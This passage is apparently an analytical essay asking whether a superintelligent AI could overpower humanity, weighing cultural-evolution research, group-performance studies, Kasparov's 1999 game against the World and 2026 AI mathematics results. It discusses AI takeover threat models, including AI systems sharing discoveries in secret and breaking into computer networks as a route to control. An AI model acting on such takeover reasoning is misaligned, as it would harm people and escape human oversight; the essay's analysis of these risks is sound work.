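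The idea of spillovers does not depend on Lynn's figures, and the Trevithick example does not use test scores. But Trevithick is a single case, and Britain also had coal and a strong navy. The safest conclusion is that an inventor's intelligence can add far more to a society's power than to the inventor's own, though nobody has a good measure of how much more.

A single AI system somewhat cleverer than any person might end up like Trevithick, enriching others but not itself. Many such systems, working together and keeping the benefits among themselves, would be more like Britain. Patel makes the second comparison when he predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, without any single AI outthinking the world.

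## Why humans dominate other species: individual brains or shared culture

Like Britain in Patel's example, our species may owe its power to many minds working together rather than to the quality of each one. This matters for the common warning that superintelligent AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, which uses the same reasoning as Bostrom's comparison with gorillas. If humans dominate because each human brain is far more powerful than an ape's, a more powerful mind might dominate us in turn. But if humans dominate because they share what they learn and pass it on, a single machine with a better mind may gain much less from that advantage.

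The analogy also relies on a single case. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than lions and leopards, but they don't rule these cats, which quite often kill them. Something about humans seems to set them apart from other animals. Future AI might be set apart from humans in a similar way, but the author sees no reason to be 90 per cent confident of that.

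### Alice and Bob

Grace thinks the divide is mostly cultural, and illustrates this with two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius, and Bob is an ordinary American today. Alice might need a whole day to fetch water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents, furniture, electronics and information. Making these things took a great deal of intelligence, but Bob supplied hardly any of it. The rest came from Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also gains from better coordination. Alice can hope for, at most, an occasional meeting of several tribes with some trade, while Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet.

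Grace concludes that one human's intelligence, without a culture, achieves "nearly nothing", perhaps a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. An AI only as smart as a human should therefore do little better than Alice, unless it also had what Bob gets from his society.

Suppose it did, and that it was twice as smart as any human. Grace argues that it still wouldn't have technology twice as good as everyone else's, because each person adds almost nothing to the technology of their time, and doubling that contribution would still add almost nothing. The AI would earn a larger share of the same goods that anyone can buy. She thinks people who expect more are crediting one mind with what a whole society achieves, which was also her point about the Manhattan Project.

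Alice and Bob differ enormously in culture and only slightly in intelligence, so comparing them can show that culture matters but can't rule out that intelligence matters too. A chimpanzee living in Bob's house would have the same shops, schools and internet within reach, but could use almost none of them. Bob benefits so much from his culture because his brain can learn it. Comparing Alice and Bob therefore shows that individual intelligence is not enough for power, but leaves open how much intelligence a culture requires.

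### How culture accumulates

The fullest theory of how culture makes people powerful comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich of Harvard and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics. In their 2016 paper, *Innovation in the collective brain*, they compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons. They argue that an innovation doesn't require a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't require a particular neuron.

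Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that new ideas come mainly from luck, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally let some touch a hot stove, but he recognised what he had found because a rubber company had already told him about its problems. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both discovered natural selection, had read the same essays by Thomas Malthus and had both travelled among islands. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan did. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they picked these examples and that nobody has analysed a random sample of inventions. Muthukrishna nevertheless concludes in LSE's *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) that, for an innovator, "it's better to be social rather than smart".

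Henrich had published a mathematical model of the process in 2004. In each generation, *N* learners all copy the most skilled member of the generation before. Copying is imperfect, so the typical learner falls short of the teacher by an amount *α*. But the results vary, with a spread *β*, and now and then a lucky or gifted learner surpasses the teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With the probability curve that Henrich chose, the best learner's skill differs from the teacher's, on average, by

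−*α* + *β* (0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the total is positive, skill grows from one generation to the next, and if it is negative, skill declines. Suppose a craft is hard enough that *α* is seven times *β*. A group then needs about 620 learners to avoid losing ground. If *α* is eight times *β*, it needs about 1,670. A group that shrinks below the threshold gradually loses the craft, even though nobody in it has become less intelligent.

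Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that even the size of the human brain is partly a product of culture. Our ancestors gained about 56 billion neurons over roughly two million years. On this theory, natural selection favoured the extra neurons because they helped people learn from and teach each other, rather than solve problems alone. Culture then supplied tools for thinking. Many societies counted "1, 2, 3, many", whereas schoolchildren today use fractions and decimals to solve problems that would have defeated the cleverest people in those societies. If so, Bob may be better than Alice at some kinds of reasoning, although she has more natural talent.

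### Children, apes and groups of students

If humans dominate because their brains are better at everything, young children should outdo apes at every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

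| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living and exchanging knowledge in cultural groups. They acknowledged that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about causes, such as using a noise to tell where a reward was hidden. The apes were bolder than the children in a separate test of temperament, and boldness had no bearing on the social scores, which counts against the objection that the tests were unfair because humans designed and ran them.

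The ages also matter, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults may therefore reason about objects better than chimpanzees do, even though the children and chimpanzees scored equally on the physical tasks. The results suggest that the ability to learn from others appears early, before school could have taught it, and is far stronger in humans. This supports the cultural theory, but that ability is itself a feature of individual brains.

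In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether the size of a group affects what it can learn and remember. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed each one a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net. Each student then played a computer game 15 times, trying to draw the tool. The larger groups developed more effective designs, as Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports. They were also better at retaining complex skills, which Yong (2013), in *United We Improve*, connects with past societies that lost technology when their populations shrank.

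Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a related experiment in which people learned to tie rock-climbing knots or to reproduce a picture with image-editing software, and then taught the next generation of participants. Some learners had more teachers than others. By the final generation, the worst of those with more teachers outperformed the best of those with fewer. The learners with more teachers had copied different things from different teachers and combined them.

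Henrich and Muthukrishna say the collective brain "dominates any differences among individual brains". That fairly describes these experiments, which varied the number of teachers a great deal. But all the participants had ordinary human brains, so the quality of the brains hardly varied. Like the Alice and Bob example, the results therefore don't show what would happen if the brains differed as much as a human's and a chimpanzee's.

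### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain a case from prehistoric Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued in 1971 that the islanders' technology then slowly declined. Henrich proposed that isolation had left them with too few people to learn from to sustain difficult skills. If he is right, people with normal brains lost technology because their network had shrunk.

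*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects this explanation. Archaeologists know of only one kind of artefact that the Tasmanians stopped making, the bone point, which disappeared around 4,000 years ago. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they disappeared, the Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make, and kept up a rich repertoire of song and dance. It is therefore unlikely that they gave up bone points because the skill had become too difficult to pass on.

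Vaesen and colleagues also object to the model's assumption that everyone copies the best performer. In small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. When the researchers simulated learners who copied only a parent, group size had no effect on skill. They also searched for studies of real societies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and found eight. Two supported an effect of population size, one covering 10 peoples in Oceania and the other 45 small-scale societies that produced their own food. The other six did not, and in four of those, a culture's complexity correlated only with how risky its environment was.

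Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), and in 2023 Henrich and Muthukrishna still maintained that a large body of evidence supports the importance of population size. Tasmania now looks like a poor example of the effect, which seems inconsistent outside the laboratory. But the argument about AI needs only the weaker claim that people get most of their abilities from a stock of knowledge they did not create, as Tasmanians who could build canoes had learned how from others. Vaesen and colleagues do not dispute that claim.

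### The long wait for human power

The timing of human dominance is further evidence against explaining it by individual brains. In *Better without AI*, quoted in a comment under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, David Chapman says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans "were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that human skulls probably stopped getting larger at least 200,000 years ago, and that brains may have shrunk over the last 20,000 years.

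Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. Muthukrishna and Henrich write that a group of people left Africa about 60,000 years ago, and that by about 12,000 years ago humans had colonised most of the planet's major ecosystems, including deserts and frozen tundra. Chimpanzees have never lived outside Africa. But that expansion also depended on tools and know-how that people taught one another, so it doesn't undermine Chapman's main point that human power has grown enormously while human brains have stayed roughly the same.

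Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses this history to argue that AI cannot repeat the human leap. He says the leap happened between early and modern humans, when people gained symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. In his view, humans have already gone from having neither to having both, so an AI could only extend them. He also argues that future AI will not be as incomprehensible to people as human affairs are to chimpanzees, because people have general theories in physics, economics and game theory that would apply to any mind.

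His account of the past is convincing, but his conclusion about power doesn't follow from it. Societies with guns and ocean-going ships have conquered others that also had language and cumulative technology. The difference between them was one of degree, not a step from zero to one, and it was still decisive. People can also understand an opponent in general terms and still lose, just as someone who knows how a chess program works can lose every game to it.

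In a similar hypothesis that he labels speculation, the AI researcher Joar Skalse suggests that humans may have an innate capacity for complex language that every other species lacks, and may otherwise be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. He thinks this would roughly fit what we observe, including reports that children who grew up among animals did not seem much better than animals at solving problems. If language was a gain that can only happen once, AI might come to exceed us without becoming unimaginably superior.

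The feral children are weak evidence, because there are few reliable cases and severe neglect may have harmed their development. The hypothesis is also less reassuring than it seems, because machines no cleverer than human geniuses could still run faster than people and exist in many copies, as Skalse accepts. If true, it would mainly change how such machines could be controlled, since people could use them one at a time and stop them from forming a society of their own.

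### Whether culture needs a better brain

Defenders of the chimpanzee analogy can accept this whole history and reply that chimpanzees had just as much time to build a civilisation. On this view, culture depends on brains that can create and absorb it, so a small mental difference was decisive.

Muthukrishna and Henrich's own work supports the reply. The human brain is about 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's. In the pair's computer simulations of evolution, cumulative culture appeared only under a narrow set of conditions. One that helped was having "smart ancestors", who were good at learning by themselves and so built up knowledge worth copying. Another was accurate copying, which depends partly on mental abilities such as imagining what someone else is thinking.

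*Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews studies which found that species in which certain brain regions are larger tend to innovate more, use more tools and learn more from one another. Chimpanzees also have some culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which several animals' explorations combined into a new technique, which others then learned by watching. Chimpanzees therefore differ from humans partly in degree, but their inventions rarely build on one another.

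Henrich's formula helps explain how a small difference could have had such a large effect. A species that copies slightly more accurately than another has a slightly smaller *α*. If that raises the total from just below zero to just above it, skills that would have faded will improve from one generation to the next. After enough generations, the two species' technologies will have almost nothing in common, although their brains differ only a little.

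It is less clear how inventive individuals have to be. *Not by transmission alone* emphasises that somebody must invent a new behaviour before anyone can copy it. But *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites experiments in which selective copying improved solutions even though the participants did not understand why the solutions worked. Culture seems to require some inventiveness and a great deal of good copying, but there is little sign that it requires geniuses.

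The reply is therefore right that better brains were probably necessary, and Grace's "nearly nothing" is misleading if it suggests that they hardly mattered. But this supports only part of the analogy. The human advantage was decisive because it started a process that chimpanzees could not join, and even then humans took well over 100,000 years to dominate the planet. To repeat this, AI would need an ability that starts a similar process that humans cannot join.

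Copying is a plausible candidate. A commenter on the forum post points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI could copy itself in minutes or even seconds. In Henrich's terms, a perfect copy has an *α* of zero, so no group would be too small to preserve a skill. Another participant replies that AI may well be much better than humans at passing on knowledge, but that this might matter less than being able to pass it on at all. Human history can't settle the disagreement, since no species has ever been able to copy a trained mind.

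### What an AI inherits from human culture

Unlike Alice, a language model learns from far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. One participant in the same discussion says such models exploit the "culture overhang" of the internet, and doubts that someone with the same code and computing power in 1950 could have got a model to do very much. This supports the cultural theory, because the model's abilities come largely from what people have written down. But it also means an AI doesn't have to spend 100,000 years accumulating a culture before it becomes powerful.

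Grace accepts this. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans at extracting information from the shared stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. They might then be even better placed to compete with people if human dominance comes from shared culture than if it comes from individual intelligence. Muthukrishna and Henrich's account of invention suggests another advantage. They trace some of Albert Einstein's thought experiments to his job at a patent office, where he evaluated devices for synchronising clocks. If new ideas often come from connecting old ones, a system that has read about every field has many more connections to try than a person does.

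Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws a more sceptical lesson from Henrich. He argues that general intelligence has collective preconditions, including institutions and the transmission of knowledge, so scaling up AI models is not enough to produce it. But a model that learns from human writing and works inside human organisations can draw on much of what humans have already built. Bakshi's argument therefore supports the claim that AI depends on culture more strongly than the claim that AI will lack it.

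Writing leaves out a good deal, including the tacit knowledge that Henrich and Muthukrishna discuss, which no manual can convey and people pick up through apprenticeship and practice. They cite Hidalgo, Hausmann and colleagues, who found that countries cannot innovate in an industry unless they already have related ones, and who attribute this to tacit knowledge. An AI might have read everything published about making computer chips and still not know the adjustments that an experienced technician makes without thinking. It could learn some of these from sensors or robots, or by questioning the technician. Grace expects that AI systems could acquire most such knowledge if they had the same opportunities as people, but someone would have to provide those opportunities.

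Equipment raises a similar problem. As Grace notes, a factory lets its owner benefit from its builders' thinking, even if nobody wrote that thinking down and the owner doesn't understand it. To get this benefit, which reading can't provide, an AI has to own the factory, rent it, take it over or work for someone who has it.

The largest gap may be in working relationships. Bob does not know how to make his furniture either. He has it because he has a job, a bank account and legal rights that other people respect. Grace observes that a person's power varies enormously with what society allows them to do, and that people may decide not to allow AI systems to do much. By default, the income from an AI's work goes to its owner. An AI might still gain some influence, for example by writing effective advertisements that also slightly further its own goals. This gap is also the easiest to close,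 because companies that want more work from an AI have a reason to give it accounts, tools and people to work with.

Even if an AI had all of this, the chimpanzee analogy would be weaker because people can use what AI systems discover, whereas chimpanzees could not use what humans discovered. Grace expects moderately superhuman AI to sell its work and add to the shared stock of knowledge, and sees no more reason for it to build a separate stock than for a household to do so today. For related reasons, some researchers expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, with people and AI systems advancing together. The analogy would fit much better if AI systems began to share discoveries among themselves in secret, or faster than people could learn them. Humans might then be unable to use those discoveries, even if no single AI was much more intelligent than a person.

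## When one exceptional mind can beat many ordinary ones

People may owe most of their power to what they share, but an individual can still beat a group in some contests. The result depends on how the contest combines people's efforts. A thousand casual players would struggle to beat a world chess champion, but twenty office workers would beat the strongest weightlifter in a tug of war.

### Three kinds of task

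The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks in 1972. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) explains how group size affects the three types of task that researchers have studied most.

On an additive task, such as pulling a weight, the group's result is the sum of its members' contributions. Twice as many equally strong people could pull twice as much.

On a best-attempt task, which Steiner called disjunctive, the group has to settle on one answer, so it can do as well as its best member. Solving a problem is the usual example. Extra people raise the chance that somebody succeeds, but each one adds less than the last. If each person has a 50 per cent chance of finding the solution, the chance that at least one of two people working separately finds it is 75 per cent. With twenty people, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a million, so a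 twenty-first adds almost nothing. If the problem is too hard for everyone in the group, adding more people of the same ability doesn't help.

On a weakest-link task, which Steiner called conjunctive, everybody has to succeed. Roped climbers move at the speed of the slowest, and a larger party is more likely to include someone very slow. The same logic applies to plans. If a plan has 100 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of working, the whole plan works only about 37 per cent of the time. Someone who makes one step perfect raises that chance by less than half a percentage point.

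Real groups usually do worse than this arithmetic allows. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that people pulling together fail to pull at the same moment, and that brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than the same people working apart, mainly because only one person can talk at a time. On best-attempt tasks, a group may reject a member's correct answer. In a 1954 experiment, E. Paul Torrance gave problems to three-man US Air Force crews. One crew in ten failed to choose the correct solution when the pilot had it, compared with one in three when the gunner, who ranked lowest, had it. Groups avoid this mistake more easily if everyone can recognise the right answer on hearing it, which psychologists call a eureka effect.

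### A worked example

Whether one exceptional mind can beat many ordinary ones depends heavily on the kind of task. Suppose that ability at some task follows a bell curve. The best of 100,000 people will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of all 8 billion about 6.4. Multiplying the number of people by 80,000 improves the best by only two standard deviations.

Now suppose that an AI is 8 standard deviations above the mean. On a best-attempt task it beats everyone alive, and recruiting more people would be hopeless, since it would take about 200,000 times the present population to expect even one person that good. (Real abilities may not follow a bell curve so far from the middle, so the figures are only an illustration.)

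Suppose also that the same AI gets through as much work as 100 people. On an additive task, it would contribute only as much as those 100 people. Adding it to a project with a staff of 100,000 would increase the labour by 0.1% and shorten a three-year project by about a day. On a weakest-link task, it might contribute nothing, because the result would still depend on the worst performer.

Grace describes a best-attempt task in a footnote to her essay. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, human society can't solve a 10 either. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best human, but on this measure it has surpassed all of humanity. Defenders of the AI argument could use this to explain how a small lead over the best individual becomes a lead over humanity as a whole.

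People can often split a level 10 problem into easier ones, though the footnote assumes they cannot. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by completing a chain of results to which many others had contributed. A group can therefore sometimes do better than its best member alone, and the AI would need a larger lead to stay ahead of the group.

### Von Neumann and the Manhattan Project

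Most large undertakings combine all three kinds of task, as the Manhattan Project did. This helps explain Grace's point that John von Neumann didn't reduce the project to an afternoon. Most of its hundred thousand workers built and ran the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium, and that work was largely additive. Von Neumann helped with a best-attempt problem, which was how to shape explosives to squeeze a plutonium core evenly. One good idea there could be worth more than a thousand extra workers. But a bomb needs both a design and uranium or plutonium, so a perfect design in 1943 would have had to wait for the plants to produce enough material.

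Grace accepts that a few individuals may have saved the project a lot of labour. She thinks the most likely candidates managed the project rather than doing the science. The arithmetic supports this, since a manager who makes 100,000 people 1 per cent more productive contributes as much as 1,000 extra workers, ten times what the imaginary AI contributes by working alone. But a manager can only do this if people follow instructions, so an AI in that role would need the kind of authority that Patel emphasises.

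The example has a weakness as evidence about superintelligence, because a good enough idea can remove additive work altogether. If someone had thought of a far easier way to enrich uranium, the project might have needed a fraction of its staff. Von Neumann did not find such a method, but he was human, and his failure doesn't show that none existed.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's leading chess player, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World Team, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov had 12 hours to choose each move. Four teenage chess stars then had 12 hours to recommend replies, and the public had 18 hours to argue on a forum and vote. The team played the move with the most votes.

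Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, did much to turn this crowd into a team. She kept updating a tree of possible continuations with the forum's suggestions and refutations, so people could avoid repeating one another's work and see why she preferred a move. A group of Russian grandmasters sent her ideas. The team's tenth move had never been played in a recorded game, and from then until the fiftieth move the voters followed her every recommendation.

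Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into any other game. Computer analysis later showed that the position after the fiftieth move was a draw with perfect play. The World Team made its losing mistake on move 54, when it followed Krush's advice. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have kept the game drawn.

Choosing a chess move is a best-attempt task, and on move 54 the team had a good enough attempt available. Like Torrance's crews, it lost because its members could not tell which of their answers was right, since a complicated endgame produces no eureka effect. Still, thousands of players, mostly far weaker than Kasparov, came close to drawing with him. Three years earlier, an online crowd had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov, another champion. The organisers of the Kasparov game added the advisers to avoid a repeat,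 so better coordination probably made much of the difference.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) estimates that the voters had about 10¹⁸ synapses (connections between nerve cells) in total, yet they lost to a man with about 10¹⁴. He attributes the loss to how little information people can pass to one another. A player who had analysed one line deeply had to explain it in words, and could not copy that understanding to a hundred other players so that each could explore a different variation.

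Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts. He accepts that this weakens the evidence "substantially". Kasparov also consulted two strong players, and the World Team used chess programs, so the game did not test one unaided mind against a crowd.

The rules of chess also deprived the crowd of its usual advantage, the ability to act in many places at once. Fifty thousand people could make only one move at a time. In a war or a market, an opponent who was better than any one of them would have to deal with all of their actions.

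### Whether civilisation wastes its minds

Yudkowsky bases his larger argument on science rather than chess. He believes that science gains remarkably little from extra scientists. There were vastly more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, yet he sees no more relative change in the later period. He thinks an extra decade does far more for a field than extra people do. He admits that he is judging many fields he knows little about.

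Some of the explanations he considers would apply to machines too. Problems may get harder as a field grows, or each discovery may depend on the one before, leaving newcomers nothing useful to do. He thinks the cause is more likely to be people and their institutions. Scientists may cling to old theories until they retire, and universities may produce doctorates without knowing how to produce researchers. He also wonders whether any organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", with everyone else giving up on doing anything important. That would explain why a start-up with ten employees often seems about as innovative as a corporation with ten thousand. He concedes, though, that this mechanism isn't very plausible and that the sociology of science isn't his subject.

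The poor returns from adding people to a field have a simpler explanation than badly run institutions. If progress comes mainly from the best attempts, the bell curve alone predicts such returns. In the worked example, 80,000 times as many people brought only two standard deviations of improvement. Machines of a given quality would face the same diminishing returns. This removes some of the evidence that human institutions are badly run, but Yudkowsky's main conclusion still stands and may even be stronger, because on such tasks one better mind can be worth more than a very large number of ordinary ones.

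He then asks how much thinking an AI would have to match. Seven billion people, with 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 synapses per neuron and about 100 signals a second, come to nearly 10²⁶ operations per second. He argues that this much computation, used perfectly, should achieve at least as much as seven billion von Neumanns who could read one another's minds, since von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than anyone else's. Our civilisation achieves far less. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years learning what others already know, work only part of the day, and lose time to bureaucracy. Even at their best, they think with brains that did not evolve for science. Kasparov, for example, could hold his own against the computer Deep Blue, but a later chess program far surpassed him while using only 2.8 billion operations per second.

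The argument is strong for a narrow research problem. Suppose 10,000 people work on a problem and each thinks about it productively for two hours a day. On average, about 830 people are then thinking about it at any given moment, a tiny part of humanity. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete with the human effort on such a problem.

But Yudkowsky is comparing an AI with civilisation's work on particular problems, such as improving AI algorithms or predicting the shapes of proteins. Farmers, soldiers and electricians don't work on those problems, so his calculation rightly leaves them out. Their labour does matter to who controls the world, because an AI would have to overcome these people, replace them or persuade them to help. Yudkowsky also considers the objection that an AI, like humanity, might have to spend most of its effort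 on supporting itself. He replies that one AI well ahead of its rivals could support itself with little effort, but that if many AIs competed for the same jobs, they would drive down the pay.

### Whether a group is as clever as its cleverest member

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) measured how well small groups combine their members' abilities. In two studies, they gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, just as individuals do on mental tests. In the first study, a single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. It also predicted how well each group played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

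This factor had surprisingly little to do with the members' own intelligence. Across both studies, its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average score and 0.19 with the highest score in the group. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking. On a design task in the second study, intelligence predicted how well people did alone, with a correlation of 0.33, but a group's average intelligence did not reliably predict how well the group did.

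If these results generalise, a group's organisation can matter more than its members' intelligence, which would support the critics of the AI argument. Other researchers have disputed the results. Crede and Howardson, in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), re-examined the evidence for a general factor and found it insufficient. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Rowe, Hattie and Munro, in *High-performing teams* (2024), tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. Individual and collective intelligence both predicted the students' marks for group assignments, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.47. Rowe and colleagues also cite experiments by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

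Woolley has since helped to refine the theory. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 1,356 groups from 22 studies and concluded that collective intelligence emerges from memory, attention and reasoning. These appear to be the same studies that Woolley and her collaborators had pooled before. Rowe and colleagues had criticised that earlier analysis for leaving out work by other laboratories, most of which reached different conclusions.

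Conversation and cooperation seem to affect a group's performance, but it would be unsafe to conclude that individual intelligence hardly does. These findings reveal little about superintelligence, because the groups were tiny and made up of ordinary people, so nobody tested what happens when one member, or one opponent, is far better than everyone else. AI teams can waste talent too. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents did at least as well as their average member but worse than their best one.

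### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics comes close to a pure best-attempt task, because one correct proof settles a question no matter how many people have failed to find it, and experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. If small leads over individuals can become leads over whole professions, that should happen first in mathematics, as it did in 2026.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that points arranged in a square grid give somewhat more than *n* such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that as *n* grows, the number of pairs would eventually fall below *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI found a family of arrangements that breaks this limit. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems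 Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

A single OpenAI model, which the company describes as a general-purpose reasoning model, disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by outside mathematicians, the model generated the proof "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), called the disproof the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he found exciting in itself.

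Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, pointed out that humans had still taken part in the research. According to *OpenAI Model Overturns an 80-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture* (Nan, 2026), a Chinese news report, he credited the AI's success to its persistence with approaches that people would have judged not worth more of their time. If Bloom is right, the model may not have been much cleverer than the best mathematicians on this problem.

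A team of weaker agents later came close to the same solution. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds they shared partial results, objections and failed attempts, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The researchers already knew that the conjecture had been resolved, which made the test easier than the original discovery. Even so, the result suggests that good organisation can partly make up for a weaker model, as Krush's analysis tree did for weaker chess players.

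Mathematicians can check what a machine finds instead of trusting it, and this is especially easy for some counterexamples. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find four that do: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. This is a eureka effect in its strongest form, because anyone can confirm the answer by doing the sum.

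After the unit distance result, OpenAI announced on 1 August that a model named Astra had made ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three other problems posed by Erdős, Quanta Magazine reports.

### Why mathematicians still run mathematics

On these problems AI did better than the entire profession, yet no AI took charge of mathematics. Neither did Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 after others had failed for a century, then turned down the prizes and withdrew from the field. People control a profession by appointing people, awarding money, editing journals and deciding which questions matter. Proving theorems helps someone gain that control only if they want it and others are willing to give it to them.

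The AI systems also could not keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI chose when to announce the unit distance result, outside mathematicians checked it, and once it was public anyone could build on it. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) describes a surge of interest in the question. Will Sawin soon gave an explicit arrangement with about *n* to the power 1.014 pairs. Senger had been stuck since 2021 on an attempt to lower the known upper limit of *n* to the power 4/3, and he published that work. The AI's discovery thus gave human mathematicians more to work with, much as Grace expects moderately superhuman systems to do by contributing to a shared stock of knowledge.

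Some influence shifted to the company rather than the model. The public could not use the system that found the proof. Hulick (2026) reports in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result challenges mathematicians' norms about checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open. If mathematicians come to depend on models that a few companies own, those companies could influence which problems receive attention.

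The example shows that outperforming every expert does not automatically bring control. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that tries to gain control, since nothing suggests that these systems were trying to, and a theorem about points on a plane would have been little use to them if they were. Other best-attempt tasks would be more useful for gaining control. Breaking into a computer network is one, because an attacker needs only one way in, while the defenders have the weakest-link task of closing every gap. A single exceptional mind might beat thousands of competent defenders, but running whatever the network controls would then take a great deal of additive work.

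## Whether superior skill can overcome greater resources

An AI that breaks into a network or solves a hard problem has won a single contest. To take control of the world, it would have to keep winning against opponents who start with far more people, money and weapons. The argument for AI takeover therefore depends on the premise that the AI's advantage in intelligence will outweigh all of these.

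### Knowing who will win without knowing how

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this premise in "We'd Lose", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Quirk explains in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly favourable review, that they divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it goes into hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a hard call how an AI would fight humanity, but "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could win.

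Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). When Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, a weak player can't guess either one's next move, but can predict that Kasparov will win. A visitor to a strange city doesn't know which turns a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but expects to arrive there, knowing that the friend wants to reach the airport and is able to.

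The Kasparov example is a good answer to critics who want a detailed plan of attack before they take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that an AI would be able to defeat humanity. People trust Kasparov to win because of his record, and no superintelligence has a record of defeating humanity. The example also assumes that both players start with the same pieces, and the prediction would be much less safe if Kasparov had to play without his queen.

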